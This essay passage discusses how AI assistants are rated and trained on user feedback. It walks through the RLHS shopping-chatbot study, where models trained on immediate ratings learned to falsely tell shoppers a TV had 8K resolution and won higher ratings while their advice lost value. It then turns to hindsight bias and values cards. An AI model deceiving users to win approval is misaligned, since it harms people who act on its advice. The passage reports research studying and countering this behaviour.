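Developers rarely train on raw thumbs ratings alone, so the researchers also tested one of Anthropic's preference models, a kind of reward model. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 responses to each, and had the preference model choose among them. This barely changed the share of responses that took over the user's judgement, so the preference model neither shared the bias in the thumbs ratings nor corrected for it.

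### Rating the advice after seeing the outcome

If people rate advice too early, developers could ask for the ratings later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain why this should help, using a chatbot that advises shoppers.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. Buying a suitable set at the lowest price is worth 1 to her, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. One chatbot falsely tells her that the first set has 8K, and she is 90% sure that this is true. She expects a value of

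0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

An honest chatbot tells her that none of the televisions will do, so she buys nothing and expects a payoff of 0. If she rates both chatbots immediately, she rates the lying one higher. Once the television has arrived, the payoff from the lie is −1 and the payoff from honesty is still 0, so her ratings should reverse.

More generally, her two ratings should reflect

rating at the time: Σ P(outcome, as she believes it) × value of the outcome

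rating in hindsight: Σ P(outcome, as the world has it) × value of the outcome.

A chatbot can raise the first sum by changing what she believes, but it can raise the second only by helping her get a better outcome.

Liang and colleagues simulated both the shoppers and the outcomes, because waiting for real deliveries would be slow and real people would suffer from bad advice in the meantime. A large language model played a shopper who talked to the chatbot and decided what to buy. The shopper learned how the purchase had turned out before saying which of two chatbots had served it better. The researchers trained smaller models on 10,000 of these comparisons, and trained other models on judgements the simulated shopper made before learning the outcome. In the simulation, these other models earned steadily higher ratings while the real value of their advice fell below zero.

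The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who received a requirement such as 8K resolution and shopped from an imaginary store:

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning it (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
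| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that saw only the first row would have no reason to prefer the second chatbot, which does better in the other three. Regret here means a buyer chose to return the item.

This is the clearest evidence that immediate and later ratings can differ, but the later ratings came only a few minutes after the first, in the same session. The outcome was also easy to simulate, because a product table shows whether a television has 8K. To simulate Maya's call, a model would have to predict how her friend would react and whether Maya would be glad she called, which is what the assistant was trying to find out. Liang and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate simulation gives the chatbot no incentive to deceive, because nothing it tells the user affects the simulated outcome. But a simulation that wrongly predicts that everybody enjoys long calls would still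 teach an honest chatbot to give Maya bad advice.

### Later judgement is a self-report too

When people judge a decision by its result, their judgement partly reflects luck. If the assistant suggests a call and it goes badly because the friend has just missed a train, Maya might mark the suggestion down on Sunday, even though it was sensible given what anyone knew at the time.

Luck matters less with more cases. Suppose calls go well 70% of the time and texts 50%. If Maya tries each once, the text does better 15% of the time, the call does better 35% of the time, and they tie the other half. If she tries each a hundred times, the text comes out ahead well under 1% of the time. A company with many users can average over that many cases, but Maya would need months to collect them.

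Averaging doesn't remove a bias that people share. Once they know how something turned out, people tend to think they could have seen it coming, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Maya may decide that the assistant should have known her friend would be in a bad mood. She may also defend a choice because she made it, in which case her later approval would be weak evidence about the advice. The assistant could show her what it knew at six o'clock and ask whether the suggestion was reasonable, but she would still know how the call went.

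One measure in these studies avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Liang and colleagues calculated the value of each decision from the shopper's requirement, the item and its price. The results also support the hindsight ratings in the same experiment, which could otherwise reflect little more than disappointment with a bad television.

The other studies are less protected against errors in self-report. Twitter measured time on the platform directly, and Milli and colleagues got similar results for anger when GPT-4, rather than readers, labelled the tweets. But their finding that users didn't want the political tweets depends on what users said. Cheng and colleagues also relied on self-report, but they assigned people to the two models at random, so a general tendency to think well of oneself can't explain why one group thought better of themselves than the other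 did. Sharma and colleagues had neither an outside measure nor random assignment.

In the shopping experiment, the researchers told the shopper what to want, so they could score her decision without asking her. Nobody can assign Maya her reasons for calling a friend, so this experiment, though the cleanest of these comparisons, leaves out the part of the problem that values cards address.

Researchers can also assign advice at random and later ask people how they are, without mentioning the advice. The answers would still be self-reports, but people would have less reason to use them to defend their choices. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use that measured well-being, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit. According to the title of one, people readily follow personal advice from AI, but it doesn't improve their well-being.

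### Asking away from the moment of temptation

A values card has one advantage over a thumbs-up because the interviewer asks Maya about calls from weeks or months ago. She already knows how they turned out, and no new clip is about to start while she answers. Edelman and colleagues hope that structured records of value will make it harder to mistake addictive scrolling for real connection. Asking Maya when she isn't scrolling should help with that.

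But her memories are open to hindsight bias. She remembers the call about the new kitchen because she later learned that her friend's husband had moved out the week before it. Her friend's silence about him now seems obviously significant, but on most calls when her friend doesn't mention him, he is probably just at work. Her card may therefore give too much weight to what her friend leaves out, and an assistant that followed it could make her worry needlessly every week. An interviewer could check for this by asking about a call when she noticed a similar silence and nothing was wrong.

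The card is also a poor guide to what she will do at nine in the evening. It records what she attends to once she is on the phone, but whether she calls at all may depend on how tired she is and whether the next clip plays automatically. The card could be completely accurate and she could still watch videos on six evenings out of seven. The interviewer could ask what goes through her mind on those evenings, but she would be describing a state she isn't in during the interview. To learn what happens on those evenings, the assistant also needs the viewing log or her answer to a quick question at nine.

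Her approval of the card is also an immediate rating, given at the end of a conversation with a chatbot that may have been agreeing with her for 15 minutes. The results from Cheng and colleagues give a designer reason to expect that some of her approval reflects the chatbot's agreement with her. The designer could ask her again the next morning with almost no extra effort.

None of the studies in this section tested advice guided by a values card, and participants in the 2023 trial received no such advice. A direct test could give several hundred people a month of suggestions for their evenings. Half would get suggestions based on their cards, and half would get suggestions based on a paragraph they had written about the same friendship. The researchers would record what people did each evening, ask for a rating at the time, and ask again four weeks after the last suggestion.

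They would also need to ask about the suggestions people ignored. If Maya turned down a suggested call on Tuesday and watched videos instead, and a month later wished she had made the call, the card would have predicted her later judgement better than her behaviour did. If she was still glad she had watched the videos, the assistant should give more weight to what she does at nine.
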